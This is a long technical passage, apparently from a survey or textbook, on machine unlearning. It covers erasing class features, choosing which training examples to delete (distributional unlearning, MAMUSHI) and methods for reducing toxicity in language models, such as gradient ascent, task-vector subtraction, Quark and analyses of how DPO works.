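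The table shows averages over 21 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. The two probes, one linear and the other a neural network, predict the forgotten class. The detector predicts only whether a picture belongs to any forgotten class, and 50% is chance level. QLEACE extends LEACE by equalising the groups' covariances as well as their averages.

| Features | Recognised by linear probe | Recognised by neural network | Detector's AUROC |
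|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.1% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| Retrained network | 78.4% | 80.9% | 95.7% |
| LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% | 83.2% |
| ERASE-M | 0.04% | 0.09% | 54.1% |

Retraining barely changed what the probes could recognise. LEACE stopped the linear probe from recognising most of the pictures but had much less effect on the neural network. The linear probe's 22.8% does not necessarily contradict the LEACE guarantee, which concerns average loss rather than the number of correct answers.

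ERASE without the extra statistics also did well against the probes, at 0.05% and 3.0%, but it does not hide that an edit took place. With 20 classes removed from CIFAR-100, a detector reached an AUROC of 90.4% on ERASE and 50.4% on ERASE-M. Both versions kept most of the features' usefulness for new tasks, such as recognising people who were not in the original training data. They also handled deletion requests orders of magnitude faster than retraining.

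ERASE requires the network to keep recognising a person who asked to be deleted, because the service uses that recognition to select which features to disguise. This protects the person from the service's customers, but their photographs still shape the weights, and anyone who obtained the network could use it to identify them. Retraining removes the photographs' influence. A service that needed both protections would have to combine the two approaches, but a retrained network has no output for the missing person that could trigger the disguise.

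Excluding a class from the training data therefore does not remove a model's ability to distinguish that class from others. These experiments used pictures and three-dimensional shapes, but the explanation is not specific to them. A language model trained on a corpus without insults would probably still have features that someone with labelled examples could use to build an insult detector. Such a detector would be useful to a moderation team, and being able to build one is no reason to expect the model to write insults. But a developer who wanted the model to have no internal representation of insults could not achieve that even by deleting every toxic comment from the training data.

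## Choosing a smaller set of examples to delete

A developer who wants a model to forget toxic comments may not have to delete all of them from the training data. Some toxic comments look like nothing else in the corpus, while others differ from ordinary ones by a word or two, so deleting some should change the data more than deleting others. Allouah and colleagues used this idea to develop distributional unlearning, a method for choosing which examples to delete. To change the model itself, the developer can then retrain on the remaining data or give the chosen examples to an unlearning method as the forget set.

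### The removal and preservation conditions

Call the distribution of unwanted examples p1, the distribution of wanted examples p2, and the distribution of the training data after the deletions p. The edited data satisfy (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p1‖p) ≥ α and KL(p2‖p) ≤ ε.

The edited data must be a poor guide to unwanted examples (the removal condition, with parameter α) but remain a good guide to wanted ones (the preservation condition, with parameter ε). A developer therefore wants a large α and a small ε.

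The conditions also bound the loss of a model trained on the edited data. If the model learns p perfectly, its average cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least α − δ1 on unwanted examples and by at most ε − δ2 on wanted ones. Here δ1 and δ2 are the parts of the divergence that come from the inputs alone and not from their labels. For a toxicity classifier, δ1 may be nearly as large as α, because comments with swear words differ from other comments in their wording, but deleting some of them may hardly change which label a given comment should get. The lower bound is then close to zero. A language model has to predict the text itself, so its lower bound is the full α.

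Allouah and colleagues worked out exactly how far the two aims conflict when p1, p2 and p are Gaussians (bell curves) with the same spread. Write D for KL(p1‖p2). For any α of at least D, the smallest possible ε is

ε = (√α − √D)².

The formula follows from the KL divergence between two such curves, which is the squared distance between their averages divided by twice the variance. Suppose the unwanted data have an average of 0, the wanted data have an average of 2, and both have a variance of 1. Then D = 2²/2 = 2. If the developer accepts ε = 0.1, the average of the edited data can be up to √0.2 ≈ 0.447 away from 2. The best choice is 2.447, on the side away from the unwanted data, where α = 2.447²/2 ≈ 3.

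Deleting all the unwanted data would give p = p2, with α = 2 and ε = 0. Giving up 0.1 nats of preservation therefore adds about one nat of removal. For toxic comments, going past p2 would mean training on text even less like toxic text than ordinary comments are, such as unusually polite comments. A model trained on such text would differ from the retrained model, so by the usual standard it would have gone too far.

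### Random and selective removal

The simplest way to delete only part of the unwanted data is random removal. It takes f of the n1 unwanted samples at random, deletes them, and fits a Gaussian to everything that remains, including the n2 wanted samples. Selective removal chooses more carefully:

1. Calculate the average of the wanted samples.
2. Measure how far each unwanted sample lies from that average.
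3. Delete the f unwanted samples that lie furthest away.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the remaining samples of both kinds.

Suppose the wanted samples are 4, 5 and 6 and the unwanted ones are −1, 1 and 3. The average of all six is 3, and the wanted average is 5. Selective removal therefore deletes −1, which raises the overall average to 3.8. Deleting 3 instead would have left the average at 3.

Selective removal helps in two ways at once, because it leaves fewer unwanted samples and those that remain lie closer to the wanted ones. If a small share q of the unwanted samples remains after random removal, they shift the fitted average by an amount proportional to q, and ε is proportional to q². After selective removal, the remaining samples lie within a distance roughly proportional to q, so the shift is at most proportional to q² and ε to q⁴. Allouah and colleagues derive the number of deletions that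 is enough to guarantee a given ε with high probability:

random removal: f ≥ n1 − n2 · √(ε/(6D))

selective removal: f ≥ n1 − √(n1·n2) · (ε/(16π))^(1/4) · e^(−D)

Both bounds assume a large enough wanted sample and a modest removal target, at most D/8 for random removal and D/4 for selective removal. If a developer makes ε 10,000 times smaller, random removal can keep only a hundredth as many unwanted samples as before, while selective removal can keep a tenth as many. Allouah and colleagues call this saving "quadratic" in their abstract. The factor e^(−D) shrinks quickly as the two distributions move apart, so selective removal has the advantage when the unwanted data closely resemble the wanted data.

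The bounds are also loose. For equal numbers of samples from two Gaussians with means 0 and 0.5 and variance 1, D is 0.125. With ε = 0.001, the formulas require deleting 96% of the unwanted samples at random or 94% selectively, while a direct calculation for very large samples gives about 90% and 42%. At least for Gaussians, selective removal therefore needs far fewer deletions than its guarantee suggests.

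### How far deletion can go

The frontier covers every Gaussian p, but deleting unwanted samples alone cannot produce every Gaussian. Selective removal keeps the unwanted samples within a certain distance of the wanted average. More of these lie on the side nearer the unwanted average than on the far side, so they pull the fitted average towards the unwanted data, apart from chance variation in small samples. With N(0,1) and N(0.5,1), the fitted average rises from 0.25 towards 0.5 as deletions continue but does not pass it. Selective removal therefore cannot reach the part of the frontier where α is larger than D.

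A one-sided rule deletes the lowest unwanted samples first and keeps the highest, including those far above 0.5. Once 30% of the unwanted samples are deleted, the remaining 70% average 0.5, so the fitted Gaussian is the same as if all of them had been deleted. The fitted average peaks at about 0.654 after 74% are deleted, where α is 0.214 and ε is 0.012. This point is on the frontier, well past D = 0.125. Further deletions bring the average back down to 0.5.

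So deletion can reach only a short stretch of the frontier beyond D. In the earlier example with averages of 0 and 2, equal numbers of wanted and unwanted samples allow a maximum average of 2.008 and an α of about 2.02. Reaching the α of 3 that the frontier permits would take about 190 unwanted samples for every wanted one, and real datasets usually have more wanted samples than unwanted ones. A developer could get further by also deleting some wanted samples, but those are the data that unlearning is meant to protect.

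The 30% result also shows a weakness in fitting a bell curve to the data. By that measure, forgetting is complete and the wanted data is unharmed, even though 70% of the unwanted samples are still in the training set. An average can miss what remains because toxic comments vary in far more ways than one number can describe.

### What the experiments found

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, the ICLR 2026 version, tests the idea on artificial Gaussian data, text messages, pictures and toxic comments. The Gaussian experiment drew 1,000 samples from N(0,1) and 1,000 from a second Gaussian with an average of 0.5, 2.5 or 5. When the second average was 0.5, selective removal needed a fifth as many deletions as random removal to reach an α of 0.06, about half the α that full deletion achieves. The calculation for very large samples gives a similar ratio, with selective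 removal deleting about 12% of the unwanted samples and random removal 56%. The gap between the methods shrank as the averages moved apart.

To measure distance on real data, the researchers turned each text into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more, and each picture into the features of a trained network. They then ranked the unwanted examples either by distance from the wanted average, as in the theory, or by a contrast score, which is the distance from the wanted average minus the distance from the unwanted average. The contrast score favours examples that are typical of the unwanted group and unlike the wanted one. On the closest Gaussians, it beat the plain distance rule when few examples were deleted but harmed preservation when many were. The one-sided rule above behaves the same way once it overshoots.

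In the picture experiment, the unwanted group was the cats in CIFAR-10. The researchers deleted a share of the cat pictures, retrained a small network for ten epochs and repeated this with 30 random seeds. Deleting the half of the cat pictures with the highest contrast scores halved the network's accuracy on cats. Random deletion had to remove about 80% of the cat pictures, 1.6 times as many, to have the same effect. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed around 82%.

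The text-message experiment used a collection of 5,574 messages, 13.4% of them spam, and treated the spam as the unwanted data. When the 70% of spam messages with the highest contrast scores were deleted, a retrained filter caught 60% of spam. With random deletion, about 90% of the spam had to be removed to reach the same rate. The filter's score on legitimate messages changed by less than 0.004 until all the spam had been deleted.

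The Jigsaw experiment most closely resembles a request to remove toxic language. The researchers used about 140,000 comments from Jigsaw, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels. They defined the unwanted group as every comment containing one of five common swear words, which made up 8.6% of the training data. They deleted some of these comments, trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity, and measured its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, on held-out comments with swear words.

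Recall stayed near 0.88 until the researchers had deleted about 80% of the profane comments. At that point, deleting by contrast score had lowered recall by nearly 20 percentage points, to about 0.7, while random deletion had to remove 95% of the comments to reach the same level. The plain distance rule, the one the theory covers, needed only 11% fewer deletions than random choice. The classifier's performance on the other comments hardly changed up to 60% deletion, then declined slowly, and dropped sharply when every profane comment was gone. Allouah and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of useful information about toxicity that profane comments carry.

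These results are harder to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers cut the other comments to five times the number of remaining profane ones after each round of deletions. The classifier would have trained on roughly 8,400 profane comments and 42,000 others at the start, and on about 1,700 and 8,400 after 80% deletion. Profane comments thus made up a sixth of the training data throughout, which may be why recall stayed flat for so long. The slow decline on other comments could come from the shrinking training set. At full deletion, the rule would leave no comments, so the researchers must have treated that point differently. The sharp drop there is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

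The reported savings depend on the baseline. The abstract of the July 2025 version reports 15–72% fewer deletions than random removal, and the ICLR abstract reports 15–82% fewer than full removal. The table shows both comparisons for the experiments on real data, using the contrast score.

| Unwanted data | Target | Contrast score deletes | Random choice deletes | Saving against random | Saving against full deletion |
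|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profane comments | recall of about 0.7 | 80% | 95% | 16% | 20% |
| Spam | recall of 0.60 | 70% | 90% | 22% | 30% |
| Cats | half the original accuracy | 50% | 80% | 38% | 50% |

In both abstracts, the largest savings come from experiments on artificial Gaussian data. According to the ICLR abstract, a domain's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of its samples. But the experiments on real data required deleting between half and four-fifths of the unwanted examples, and the saving was smallest in the case most relevant to toxic language.

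### What halving is worth for toxic text

The ICLR abstract's example of a strong unlearning effect is halving the accuracy on the unwanted data. The Jigsaw result was weaker, with recall dropping by only about a fifth. Removing a class requires much more than halving, because the standard is an accuracy of zero.

For a model that writes text, a similar goal would leave a lot of toxic output. In the earlier example of a million comments with 10,000 toxic ones, suppose the model produces toxic comments at the same rate as its training data. Deleting half of the toxic comments would reduce that rate from one in 100 to about one in 200, so a service that generated a million comments a day would still produce about 5,000 toxic ones. Meeting the goal would make a moderation classifier worse, because the classifier would miss more abuse.

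Both ranking rules delete the examples that look least like wanted text and leave the half that resembles it most. Among toxic comments, they would tend to delete strings of swear words and leave politely worded contempt, which keyword filters and commercial classifiers already miss most often. Mohanty and colleagues point out that treating all unwanted text as one distribution ignores how harassment, threats and discrimination differ in the harm they do. A rare threat might matter more than a thousand common insults, but neither ranking rule accounts for severity.

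Partial deletion makes more sense when each deletion takes substantial computation. A developer who will retrain anyway saves no computation by keeping toxic comments in the data. Partial deletion does save computation with faster unlearning methods that take longer as the forget set grows, such as those that estimate every deleted example's influence on the weights. It may save little with methods that mostly train on retained data, such as SCRUB. Keeping some unwanted examples can also preserve useful information, as may have happened with the profane comments. However, deleting only the most influential half of a person's data would not benefit someone who has asked for it to be erased.

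Allouah and colleagues also paired their selection with several unlearning methods, including fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and a simplified version of Fan and colleagues' SalUn, and compared them with retraining. This version of SalUn resets the 20% of weights that matter most to the forget set to their starting values, then fine-tunes on the retained data without random labels.

### Replacing KL divergence with a hypothesis test

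KL divergence can make removal look complete when it is not. If a rare slur appears in some toxic comments but never in the edited data, KL(p1‖p) is infinite, so the removal condition holds for every α, even if all the other insults remain.

Pandey and Kulkarni proposed a stricter definition in May 2026. Imagine an inspector who receives one example and has to decide whether it comes from the edited data or the unwanted data. The inspector may flag an edited example by mistake (a false alarm) or fail to flag an unwanted one (a miss). The trade-off function T(p, p1) gives the lowest possible miss rate for each permitted rate of false alarms. With Gaussians as the yardstick, the two conditions become

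T(p, p1) ≤ T(N(0,1), N(α,1)) and T(p, p2) ≥ T(N(0,1), N(ε,1)).

The edited data must be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as two bell curves whose averages are α standard deviations apart, and at least as hard to distinguish from the wanted data as two bell curves whose averages are ε standard deviations apart. Both conditions must hold at every false-alarm rate, so removing one rare slur is no longer enough.

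For Gaussians with the same spread, the best achievable removal is α = Δ + ε, where Δ is the distance between the unwanted and wanted averages in standard deviations. This is the frontier of Allouah and colleagues in different units. In the earlier example, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.447, which corresponds to 0.1 nats, so α is 2.447. An inspector who accepts 5% false alarms would then miss 21% of the unwanted examples, compared with 36% if the edited data matched the wanted data.

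The definition also limits how much the share of comments with any given property can differ between the edited and the wanted data. With an ε of 0.447, the share that mentions a particular religion, for example, can differ by at most 18 percentage points. This limit is loose, but it also covers properties the developer never thought to check.

Pandey and Kulkarni extend the analysis to several other kinds of data, including counts. Suppose a word appears on average three times in an unwanted text and once in a wanted one, and the counts follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counting events. The developer wants the edited and unwanted texts to be at least as easy to tell apart as Poisson counts averaging 1 and 2, and the edited and wanted texts to be no easier to tell apart than counts averaging 1 and 0.5. The edited texts may then use the word between 1 and 1.5 times on average.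 The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how well such a model fits real comments.

Its results for the two removal methods are less encouraging. In principle, α can be as large as Δ + ε. For both random and selective removal, Pandey and Kulkarni can guarantee at most Δ − ε, and ε cannot fall below a positive minimum that depends on the samples. They call the difference an "information-computation gap", but at least for one-dimensional Gaussians, part of it comes from the choice of rule rather than from limited computing power. In the earlier example, the one-sided rule passes Δ after a simple sort of the samples.

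They also find that the guarantee for selective removal beats the one for random removal only if the two averages are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples. Allouah and colleagues, however, found the largest savings when the distributions were close. The results seem to conflict because the guarantee treats every remaining unwanted sample as if it were as far from the wanted average as the furthest one, which is very pessimistic when many samples remain. With averages of 0 and 0.5, selective removal does well after deleting only 12%. The condition therefore shows when selective removal has the better guarantee, but it is a poor guide to when the method works better in practice.

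### MAMUSHI: letting a classifier rank the examples

Gaussians are a poor description of the features that language models compute from text. These consist of thousands of numbers per comment, and estimating how they all vary together is expensive and often unstable. Mohanty and colleagues therefore drop the bell curves. Their method, which they published in September 2026 and named MAMUSHI after a Japanese pit viper, works as follows:

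1. Run the unwanted and wanted texts through a language model and record its features for each.
2. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart from those features.
3. Use the network's score for each unwanted text, before its conversion into a probability, to rank the texts.
4. Delete the highest-ranked texts until the deletion budget is used up.

The score, known as the logit, is the logarithm of the odds that a text is unwanted. For a perfect classifier, Bayes' rule gives

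logit(x) = ln[p1(x)/p2(x)] + ln(π1/π2),

where π1 and π2 are the shares of unwanted and wanted texts in the classifier's training data. Suppose a comment with certain features is eight times as common among toxic comments as among ordinary ones. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, the odds are 8 to 1 and the logit is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If only a tenth of the comments are toxic, the odds fall to 8 to 9 and the logit to −0.12. Every other comment's logit falls by the same 2.20, so the ranking stays the same. The classifier thus estimates the density ratio p1/p2 without anyone having to describe p1 or p2 separately.

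For any fixed budget, the best choice is to delete the texts with the highest density ratio. Mohanty and colleagues prove this by splitting each KL divergence into a part that depends only on the size of the budget and a part that depends on which texts are deleted. If r is a text's density ratio and the training data contain equal amounts of wanted and unwanted text, deleting that text adds ln(1 + r) to the removal divergence, which should be large, and ln(1 + r)/r to the preservation divergence, which should be small. A text with r = 8 adds 2.20 to removal and 0.27 to preservation, while one with r = 0.5 adds 0.41 and 0.81. The same texts are best for both aims because the amount added to removal always rises with r and the amount added to preservation always falls.

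In the example with averages of 0 and 0.5, the density ratio is highest for the lowest samples, so MAMUSHI would follow the one-sided rule. The overshoot there does not contradict the proof, because the proof is about the remaining data as they are, not a single bell curve fitted to them.

The proof assumes that the true density ratio is known. A second theorem limits the damage from an imperfect classifier. The damage grows with the classifier's average error and with the number of texts that score close to the cut-off, where a small error can change the decision. The theorem requires the density ratio to stay within fixed bounds, so it does not cover features that appear only in toxic text.

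Mohanty and colleagues tested the method with three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, on Jigsaw comments and 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts sorted by topic. For each budget from 10% to 90%, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of a model on the wanted text plus the unwanted text that remained. They compared each model with a reference model fine-tuned on the wanted text alone, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The score was the sum of the perplexity gaps between the two models on unwanted text and on wanted text.

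On Jigsaw, MAMUSHI came closest to the reference at every budget with Llama and Gemma. With Qwen, it was slightly behind at small budgets and ahead at intermediate and large ones. On 20 Newsgroups, it came closest at every budget with all three models. Its lead was generally largest at intermediate budgets, as expected, because every method ends up with the same data once it has deleted everything.

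A further experiment measured how much of the forget set each method needed to bring the model's perplexity on unwanted text halfway to the reference. It used Qwen and 20 Newsgroups, so the unwanted text was text on a particular topic rather than toxic language. "Coreset" selects the texts closest to the centre of the unwanted group.

| Method applied to the selected texts | Random choice | Coreset | MAMUSHI |
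|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 62% | 64% | 24% |
| NegGrad+ | 61% | 26% | 21% |
| SalUn | 40% | 35% | 36% |

The choice of texts mattered most for retraining, which here means repeating the fine-tuning, not training the language model from scratch. MAMUSHI needed 24% of the forget set, compared with 62% for random choice. With NegGrad+, the much simpler coreset rule achieved most of MAMUSHI's advantage over random choice. With SalUn, the choice made little difference. Mohanty and colleagues suggest this is because SalUn removes the whole topic when given almost any subset of its texts.

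The experiment set a very loose limit on how much worse the model could get at predicting the text it was meant to keep. Perplexity on that text stayed within a factor of 5.6 of its starting value in every case, which Mohanty and colleagues took to rule out catastrophic damage. But a model whose perplexity rose from 20 to 112 would be much worse at predicting the text. They do not say how close each method came to the limit, so the table shows how many texts each combination needed but not how much the forgetting damaged the model. Retraining is the least likely to have come close, since it never trains the model against any text.

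All three language models were trained on large amounts of web text before the experiments, and some of it was presumably toxic. The reference model for Jigsaw therefore lacked only one extra batch of toxic comments, and it may still have been quite capable of generating toxic text.

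## Removing toxic language from language models

A classifier that forgets cats stops giving one of its ten answers, but toxic language is not a single answer that a language model can stop giving. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Blocking particular words would not stop it from being abusive, because most of the words in a threat also appear in recipes and news reports. A developer can measure the model's tendency to produce toxic text, meaning how often it does so in response to a given set of prompts.

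*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) supplied the most common test, which uses 100,000 sentence beginnings as prompts. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier scores their toxicity. Researchers often report the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. This share depends heavily on the number of continuations per prompt. If each continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, about 22% of prompts would lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25.

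There is usually no retrained model for comparison. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) uses a sample of harmful questions and answers as the forget set, and these need not have been in the training data. The aim is to stop a behaviour, including in response to prompts outside the forget set.

The best-known methods for removing toxic language from language models date from 2022 and 2023. Their results are out of date because they come from GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which newer models have long surpassed, but later work still uses several of the ideas.

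### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Yao and colleagues start from gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, and add two terms to limit the damage. Each step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − ε₁ · ∇L_forget − ε₂ · ∇L_random − ε₃ · ∇L_normal.

- L_forget is minus the cross-entropy loss on the harmful answers, so reducing it makes those answers less likely.
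- L_random is the average loss on unrelated, harmless answers to the same harmful questions. It trains the model to reply with something grammatical but irrelevant.
- L_normal is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current model's on ordinary questions. It keeps ordinary answers close to what they were.

The constants ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ weight the terms. The losses count only the answer tokens, because including the question made unlearning much less effective.

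Early tests on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, showed why gradient ascent is not enough on its own. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still answered with insults. Presumably it had become very unlikely to repeat those particular answers and gave other harmful ones instead. After about 1,000 batches, the insults stopped, but the model answered even ordinary questions with nonsense.

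The format of the ordinary text also matters. If the harmful examples are questions and answers and the ordinary ones are passages from books, the model can learn to write nonsense in response to any question. Yao and colleagues therefore used questions for both. The harmful ones came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers advice on crimes as well as insults, and the ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts that were not in the forget set. For both unlearning columns, training included the term for ordinary questions.

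| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

Four of the six unlearned models replied to harmful prompts mostly by repeating a single character. Yao and colleagues accept this because their method gives the model no examples of good answers to imitate. They also report that unlearning took about 2% of the time needed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. On OPT-1.3B, RLHF left 7.5% of answers harmful. Comparing that rate with the rate for a model that writes blanks makes unlearning look better than it is, but a version that used a fixed refusal in place of the random answers produced readable text, and only 3% of its answers were harmful. The answers in all these tests were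 judged by a moderation model that had been trained on the same harmful dataset.

Liu and colleagues note that some other detoxified models also refuse, answering "I'm not able to ...", because their unlearning method trained them to prefer refusals.

Gradient ascent has since become mainly a baseline. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trained one such baseline on 40,000 harmful examples from the same source. The resulting model gave roughly equal probability to every token on inputs it had forgotten, so the researchers replaced its output with a fixed reply. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making weapons, from the newer Qwen3-8B. Gradient ascent kept 87.4% of the model's general usefulness, while editing selected parts of the network kept 95.8% and removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. The results may differ for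 toxic language.

### Subtracting a toxic task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, began by making a model more toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments with high toxicity scores from Civil Comments, which moved its weights from θ to θ_toxic. The difference θ_toxic − θ is a "task vector", a record of how every weight changed as the model learned to write such comments. They then moved the original model in the opposite direction:

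θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ).

Once the task vector has been computed, the edit is a single subtraction. For example, if training on toxic text raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and the scaling factor λ is 0.5, the new value is 0.50 − 0.5 · 0.06 = 0.47. The researchers choose λ by testing several values on held-out data.

They had each model write 1,000 texts and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

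| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | over 10 billion |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting the task vector reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 and barely affected perplexity. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that it could not write any text. This version had no term to protect ordinary text, however, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method of Yao and colleagues works.

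*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that the plain version, which subtracts the whole toxic vector, failed to reduce toxicity in a larger model, Llama-2-7B, without harming other abilities. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns things that most fine-tuning teaches, and subtracting the whole vector removes those too. The researchers compared the toxic vector with seven others, from models fine-tuned on material such as physics books and novels, and removed from it what they had in common. Subtracting only the remainder lowered toxicity and preserved accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.

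### Quark: rewarding the less toxic continuations

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used no fixed forget set. The model produces its own examples, good and bad, and a toxicity classifier ranks them. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, and the classifier gives each a reward between 0 (toxic) and 1 (not toxic).
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far by reward and divides them into five equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from r₁ for the most toxic to r₅ for the least.
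3. The model trains on continuations from every group, with the group's reward token placed in front of the prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations after the token r₅, and these join the collection.

For a prompt x and a continuation y from group k, step 3 maximises the average of

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the current one and the sum runs over the tokens of the continuation. The first part teaches the model which kind of text follows which token. The KL term keeps it close to the original, and β sets how strongly. In use, the developer always puts r₅ in front of the prompt.

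Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts held out from the same dataset and on story-writing prompts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the generated text is according to a larger GPT-2 model.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Story prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 |
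|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 11.3 | 61.0% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 36.3% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 1.8% |

Google's Perspective API supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so part of the improvement could come from text that suits this particular classifier. Human raters gave some independent support, judging Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO on the main prompts, they judged each less toxic in 12% of pairs, so they did not detect the small advantage shown in the table.

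Quark also trains the model to produce its most toxic continuations after the token r₁. Someone able to insert that token would presumably get more toxic text than the developer intends. Quark separates toxic writing from ordinary use, but its objective does not require the model to lose the ability to produce it.

### Where toxicity sits in a network

Whether anything has disappeared depends on how a network produces toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in the main feed-forward part of each. If x is the list of numbers arriving at a layer, the neurons together add

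Σ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to it. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value vᵢ, which it adds when it responds. The function σ keeps the response near zero unless kᵢ · x is clearly positive. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the network's features and looked for values that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of them made swear words and insults more likely.

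They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF. For 24,576 prompts from Wikipedia they had a harmless continuation y⁺ and a toxic one y⁻, and DPO minimises

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]),

where π is the current model, π₀ is the original and σ is now the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the harmless continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

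The toxic values were still there after DPO. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99, so they pointed in almost the same directions. Many tiny weight changes had shifted x so that it no longer activated the toxic neurons. Suppose kᵢ · x was 2 before training and is 0.2 afterwards. The neuron then contributes little, but multiplying its key by 10 brings the product back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to seven neurons, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

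Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They took four models before DPO and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B, so quieter toxic neurons were not the main cause. The rest came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons, including more activity in those that push away from toxic words. About half of the neurons moved towards the toxic direction and half away from it, leaving a small net reduction in toxicity.

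When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts in all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, two models became less toxic than they were with DPO, and the other two were slightly more toxic. This corrects the account of how the bypass works, but they too found that the values hardly changed, so the evidence that DPO leaves the toxic machinery in place still holds.

### A loss that targets several layers

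If toxicity involves so many neurons, a method designed to remove facts may not suit it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested this in May 2026. Their starting point was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers developed for hazardous knowledge. For each token of the unwanted text, RMU pushes the model's features h towards a random direction u by minimising

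‖h − c·u‖²,

where c sets how far to push. A second term keeps the features of ordinary text where they were. Atil and colleagues adapted this loss to compare directions instead of distances, and the adapted version worked well on hazardous knowledge in three of four models. On toxicity it achieved a reduction of only 2–3%.

They then trained a separate linear probe at each of several layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the toxic directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so removing a single direction everywhere would miss much of the signal. Their new loss for toxic text is the average, over toxic examples x, of

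Σ (hᵢ(x) · wᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the chosen layers, hᵢ(x) is the list of features at layer i for the last token of x, and wᵢ is the toxic direction that the probe found there. If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.4, −0.2), the product is 1 and so is the loss. Moving the features to (1, 2) brings both to zero, because the features are then perpendicular to the toxic direction. The full objective adds α times a penalty for changing the features of ordinary text, and the program adjusts α during training.

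The toxic examples came from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite paraphrases, and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. The method changed nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, and reduced toxicity by 6–24%. Atil and colleagues also calculated a combined score,

(1 − toxicity) · (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75,

where accuracy refers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. A model with 30% toxicity and 62% accuracy would score 0.35.

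| Model | Original | RMU | Multi-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The multi-layer loss did best on every model, but only Llama's combined score improved a lot. Mistral also had one of the largest drops in toxicity, so its small gain in the combined score suggests that it lost general knowledge. Changing one or two layers of Llama did almost nothing, while changing three or more worked better on average, especially when they included middle and late layers.

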